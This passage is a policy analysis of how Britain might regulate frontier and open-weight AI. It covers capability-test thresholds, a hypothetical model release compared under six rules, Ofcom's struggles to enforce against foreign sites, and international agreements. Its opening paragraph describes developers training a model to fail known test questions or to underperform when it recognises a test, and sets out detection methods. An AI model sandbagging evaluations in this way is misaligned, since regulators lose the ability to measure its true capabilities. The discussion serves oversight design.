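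Developers could game any test whose result decided whether they could publish. They could train a model to fail the known questions, or to underperform when it recognised a test. AISI could respond by keeping some of its tests secret and by training the model on similar tasks before measuring it, which should reveal hidden ability. It could also compare the model's hacking score with its score on ordinary programming, since a model that programs very well but cannot find simple security flaws warrants further investigation.

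The threshold must also allow for later fine-tuning. The law could require a safety margin, for example by restricting a model at half the success rate that would worry officials in a finished attack tool. A larger margin would stay valid for longer but restrict more harmless models. AISI could estimate the margin it needs by retesting old open-weight models to see how much people have improved them.

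The government's 2024 idea of combining computing thresholds with capability tests would probably work best if a low threshold determined which developers had to notify AISI and the tests determined what happened next. Ministers would still need a power to call in suspicious models below the threshold, or the law would repeat the EU's problem with DeepSeek.

### One release under six rules

A hypothetical British company plans to publish Heron, a general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. With its refusals removed, Heron completes The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for the best existing open-weight model. Heron cannot solve Zero Energy, and its biology results are unremarkable. A closed model with similar hacking ability is already on general sale. Heron would fall below the EU's computing threshold, so its developer would have few duties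 under EU rules unless the Commission designated the model.

| Rule | When the weights go online | What defenders get | What a criminal gang can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free release with monitoring | Immediately | A warning after AISI's tests | Download Heron on the first day | Unprepared victims |
| Notice and testing | After 60 days, unless the company changes its mind | Two months' warning | Download it after 60 days | Staff time at AISI |
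| Staged release | After about six months, if the evidence is good enough | Early access and time for repairs | Try to misuse the hosted version, then download the weights | Lost sales and delayed research |
| Duties on hosts and users | Immediately, until a regulator lists it | Fewer casual attackers and better-run agents | Find a copy elsewhere | Checks by hosts and businesses |
| Liability and offences | Immediately, if the company accepts the legal risk | Possible compensation later | Download it and risk prosecution | Long and uncertain court cases |
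| Prohibition | Never, while the threshold stays the same | Hosted access only | Misuse the hosted version or use another model | Loss of all private and offline use |

With monitoring alone, a hospital would learn about Heron at the same time as its attackers. Two months' notice would help, but may not be enough time for the hospital to install new software. A staged release would give security teams six months to use Heron to look for flaws before gangs could run it privately. However, some gangs would already be misusing the closed model on general sale, so the regulator should count only the danger that open release would add when it works out what the delay is worth.

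If the rule for hosts covered only repositories, the company could avoid it by putting Heron on its own website, so the law should treat any public download site as a host. Liability would probably make the company hesitate and buy insurance, but it would not help the hospital much if the police never found the gang or identified the model it had used.

Prohibition would keep Heron's weights private the longest, but a hospital could then use Heron on confidential records only by sending them to the company. If a foreign developer published an equally good model five months later, both the hospital and the gang could use that model instead.

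The choice between notice, staged release and prohibition depends on what Heron can do and what open-weight models can already do. If an open-weight model already completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, delaying Heron would protect almost nobody, and notice would be enough. If Heron gave novices substantial help in making a pathogen, the danger would remain after six months of staged release, and only the prohibition would stop them from getting the weights.

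## How far can British rules reach foreign developers and published copies?

Britain can enforce its rules against a foreign AI company that has ties to the country, such as customers, staff or money here. It has little power over a company with no such ties, and nobody can recall a published model once thousands of people have copied it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms build the majority of the most advanced models, both closed and open-weight, and describes those firms as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach.

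Parliament often passes laws that apply to foreign companies with British customers, but making those companies obey is harder. The Online Safety Act has tested this since 2025, when Ofcom began enforcing it against foreign websites.

### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan is an American message board with more than 20 million visitors a month. About 7% of them are British, but 4chan says it has no staff, equipment or operations outside the United States. Ofcom decided that the British audience was enough to bring the site under the Act, according to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk from illegal content, and 4chan did not respond.

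Ofcom fined the company £20,000 that October and another £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for failing to check visitors' ages (Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*). 4chan had not paid the earlier fine. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded to the new one with an AI-generated cartoon of a giant hamster, according to City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine*.

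4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. The judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from lawsuits. But the judge said Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any British judgment in the United States, where the companies could ask American courts to protect them (The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*). American courts have traditionally refused to collect fines for foreign governments.

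*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) treats the remark as proof that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America. Byrne is paid to argue that, and the remark was not part of the court's decision. But Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October that if foreign courts get in the way, "we won't be able to recover that money".

By late October Ofcom had fined 11 companies a total of £7 million, and only two had paid. It appears to have been much more successful at changing what companies do than at collecting fines. Dawes said that nine of the 11 had either introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or left the British market, according to LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*. Nine days earlier she had counted three services that were still available and had not mitigated the risks (LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*).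 Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* reports that Ofcom fined four more pornography providers in December, and that all the sites involved had blocked British visitors by then.

Blocking visitors by country, or geoblocking, is imperfect. British use of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, has almost doubled since the Act took effect (Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement*). A suicide forum reportedly linked to more than 130 British deaths blocked British users, but the Samaritans found a copy that those users could still reach at another address (Ofcom (2025)). The forum later tightened its block, and Ofcom (2026) concluded that it could do no more. Ofcom cannot regulate what a site does for users elsewhere, and no British court can use the Act to shut a site down worldwide.

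Blocking British visitors to a pornography site achieves most of what Parliament wanted, because the children it meant to protect are among those visitors. Ofcom can therefore count the block as a success. The same response from an AI developer would be a failure for a law on frontier AI, because a hospital can suffer an AI-assisted attack without ever using the model, and the attackers may live anywhere. If the developer blocked British users, attackers abroad would keep the model and the hospital's security team would lose it.

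Large companies with a lot of British business behave differently from 4chan. Meta, TikTok and X went to London's High Court to challenge Ofcom's demand for detailed data on content moderation, and lost on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. The court let Ofcom decide what information it needs, as long as its decision is rational. A company that complains of the burden must prove how much extra work the demand causes, and cannot rely on its size as proof (The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026)). Parliament could give a frontier AI regulator a similar power with some confidence that the courts would uphold it.

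### Three foreign models

Suppose Parliament had passed a frontier law with testing duties and large fines.

| Case | What Britain could order | Whom it could punish | What would probably change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company sells a hosted model in Britain | Tests, incident reports, repairs, or suspension for British users | The company, through its British assets, and any staff within reach of British courts | The company complies, or British users lose the model |
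| A Chinese company with no British office publishes weights | Notice or no publication; blocks by British internet and cloud companies | The developer on paper, and British businesses that disobey | The release goes ahead, but fewer British businesses use it |
| Copies are already on thousands of machines | Removal from British hosts; a ban on running the model | Anyone in Britain caught breaking the ban | Lawful users delete it and many criminals keep it |

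The American company is the easiest to regulate. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that bailiffs can seize and sell any assets the company has in Britain. A developer with large British customers would probably never let that happen. Some developers also say they want legislation. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI laws that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

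A British order to repair a fault could also help people elsewhere, because the company would often find it simpler to correct the model for everyone than to maintain a separate British version. But the company's own government could forbid it to co-operate, as Washington's request over AISI's early access showed in September. If the orders conflicted, the company would almost certainly obey the government that controls its headquarters and most of its computers.

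A regulator would struggle to do more than write to the Chinese company. 4chan argued that even Ofcom's emails had no legal effect because Ofcom had not used the treaty procedure for serving documents, according to the law firm Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). Katten also notes that Ofcom can ask foreign courts to recognise British judgments under a 2019 convention, and that people who commit offences under the Act risk arrest if they visit Britain. However, the convention covers civil and commercial judgments, so a regulator's fine might not qualify. Arresting a visiting Chinese engineer for publishing a file would cause a diplomatic crisis without removing the file.

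In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company denied that European law applied to it. The order affected DeepSeek's own service, but people could still download its models' weights.

Duties on repositories and British cloud companies would do more to limit the release, though anyone with a VPN could get round a block on British downloads. If the Chinese company also sold a hosted version in Britain, it would have some revenue to lose.

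Even this pressure mostly disappears once the copies exist. Nobody controls every copy of a published model, whereas the suicide forum had a provider who could close the gaps in its block. A copy can run on a home computer without connecting to any outside service, so police would usually find it only after seizing the computer for another reason. Officials would do more good by testing the model and warning potential victims.

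### What leverage does Britain have?

Britain can use access to its customers as leverage over companies that sell hosted models, as long as the duties cost those companies less than their British business is worth. The threat to exclude a company is less credible when the country needs its product. Unlike 4chan, which Britain could do without, an AI supplier would be hard for many British firms to replace.

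Because Google DeepMind is based in London, officials could inspect its offices and interview its researchers, and British courts could try staff who broke the law. Officials lack this reach over other leading developers. But Google could move the riskiest work to California, and the copyright case between Getty Images and Stability AI shows that the place of training matters. Breese reports that Getty dropped its claim over the training of an image model because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK.

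Narayan has gone further, saying Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. The lawyer John Buyers told Breese that this overstated the legal position, since developers can license their training material. But if Narayan is right about the data centres, a law on training in Britain would have little to regulate, and duties on companies that sell models in Britain would matter much more.

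AISI lets Britain influence developers without compelling them. Since December 2025 the UK has co-ordinated a ten-member international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, which includes the United States and the European Union but not China (DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). If other members adopt AISI's tests, a developer that passes them in London may avoid repeating similar work elsewhere, which would give it a reason to co-operate.

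The government could also use its own spending by buying hosted AI only from developers that give AISI early access and report incidents, and by making contractors disclose which open-weight models they run. Mark Boost of the British cloud company Civo wants procurement to put "UK-built, sovereign technology first" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Civo would benefit from that policy, which wouldn't work for frontier models while Britain has no leading developer of its own. Safety conditions could apply to any supplier, though a developer that publishes its weights for free may not care whether the British government becomes a customer.

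Rules on essential services are probably the best tool for regulating open-weight models from abroad, because they apply to the British organisation using the model. A regulator could forbid an electricity network operator from using an untested agent, whoever trained it, and fine the operator for disobeying. This would reduce accidents and might encourage Chinese developers to have their models tested. But it would not stop a gang from using the same weights to attack the network.

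Using this leverage could provoke the US government. Vice-President JD Vance has criticised foreign attempts to regulate American platforms. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would let Americans sue foreign regulators they accuse of censorship, according to Byrne, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Ofcom won in September because it was immune from such lawsuits, so either bill could remove its main defence. It is less clear whether a demand to test an AI model would count as censorship.

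### Delayed launches

Smith's warning about late launches in Britain relies on a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study that supports a narrower conclusion.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and UK at the same time as the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay. The figures of 7% for the UK and 11% for the EU come from this analysis.

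The researchers tentatively identified regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, but the law responsible was mostly data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. Products involving images, sound or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text products. For example, OpenAI's video generator Sora, launched in late 2024, was still unavailable in the UK and EU in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

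Several of GovAI's findings make the 7% less alarming:

- Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.
- Meta accounts for a disproportionate share, with about 15% of its releases delayed or withheld in the UK.
- Delays became less common over time, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

The study has limits too. It omits Chinese developers, and its simple percentage counts a minor model the same as a major one. The researchers had to infer companies' motives from public sources, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit its product was not ready. GovAI did not put the study through formal peer review.

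The study also can't be used to predict the effect of a British testing law, because Britain has no such law yet. The EU's AI Act is the closest comparison, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it had delayed any releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

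Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays, probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A frontier regulator could avoid some delays by publishing clear guidance before its rules took effect. But it could not change American export controls, which GovAI thinks may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

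### Agreements with other countries

The most direct way to reach foreign developers is for their home governments to apply the same rules. Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), his model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed principles for each country to implement.

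On that model, the Manchester Compact would not remove the need for a British law, because developers would have no new legal duties until governments passed their own legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants something firmer, a global convention on AI safety and security, and has called for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. A convention would bind the countries that ratified it, but ratification can take years. In February 2026 a peer was still asking when Britain would ratify a framework convention on AI and human rights that it had signed in 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)).

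Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. AISI is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. But Britain will probably avoid any substantial move there and begin private talks instead, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, which adds that few people know what form the compact will take.

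Burnham needs American and Chinese consent, and the Trump administration resists international regulation. A person familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that Britain might have to build something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could be useful even without America and China. If Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU all required the same tests for hosted models, an American company would find it much harder to leave all those markets than to leave only Britain's. Member governments could also share incident reports and warn each other about dangerous model weights.

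A coalition could not control open release in the same way, because a model published in just one country outside it would be available everywhere. An agreement on open release would need at least the United States and China, which together have authority over most of the developers concerned. Those two governments announced their own AI dialogue in September 2026. If they agreed to test models before publication, Britain would benefit more than it could from any law of its own. But Britain is not part of that dialogue, and the two governments may settle the matters that concern them most without addressing open weights.

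The wider political trend isn't encouraging. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty, although recent advances are reviving interest in the risks. *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, by Smout and Piper, reports that the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has called for more international co-operation on testing new models. Finance ministries might listen to a central banker worried about attacks on banks, even if they are tired of general appeals about AI safety.

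Aligning with the EU would be quicker than negotiating a global agreement. Developers that sell to Europe already have duties under the AI Act, so Britain could accept the same documents and add only what the EU lacks, such as a right for AISI to test models before release. That would keep compliance costs low, but British rules would then depend on EU decisions that Britain no longer votes on. Copying the Act exactly would also mean adopting its poor threshold for open-weight models.

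Even the EU's much larger market does not guarantee that developers will comply with its rules. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research lab AIAL, examined the summaries of training data that the Act requires. Some published summaries were plainly incomplete. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, but not which version, so outsiders cannot tell what the models learned from.

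### Is it pointless for Britain to act alone?

Opponents of a British law say it would burden the few companies Britain can reach while dangerous models arrived from elsewhere. Supporters say somebody has to go first. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a peer cited the Warnock committee on fertility treatment, whose work became a model for other countries, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has ratified (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

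The Warnock committee's limit on embryo research is a good precedent for a British rule spreading abroad. In 1984 the committee proposed that scientists keep human embryos in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. Nobody could then keep one alive for that long, so the limit barely restricted researchers, and many countries adopted it. But the lack of a limit in one country posed little risk to others, whereas an AI model published abroad is available in Britain the same day. Waiting for other countries to follow is therefore much riskier with AI.

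The Chemical Weapons Convention is an agreement among governments, so it supports the case for Burnham's diplomacy more than the case for a British law. The same peer mentioned a nuclear treaty from the 1980s, presumably the one the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated between themselves and signed in 1987. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019.

Whether Britain can usefully act alone depends on the duty it imposes. Rules on how British utilities use AI would work whatever other countries did. So would a duty to report incidents, at least for companies that do substantial business in Britain, and each report could help British defenders. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would achieve very little without similar bans elsewhere, because it would bind only the few developers Britain can punish.

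The EU, California and New York have already legislated on transparency and incident reporting, so a British law on these would reinforce an existing approach. Britain could still set a precedent by giving a government institute a legal right to test models before release, and AISI could show how this works in practice. Ritchie and colleagues describe Britain as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the United States to address AI's risks. Other middle-sized countries might therefore find a British law easier to copy.

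Other governments would copy this duty only if it worked. If the largest developers gave AISI their models on time and kept launching in Britain, those governments would have evidence that it is practical. They would be less likely to try it if American companies ignored the law with the US government's support, as 4chan ignored Ofcom.
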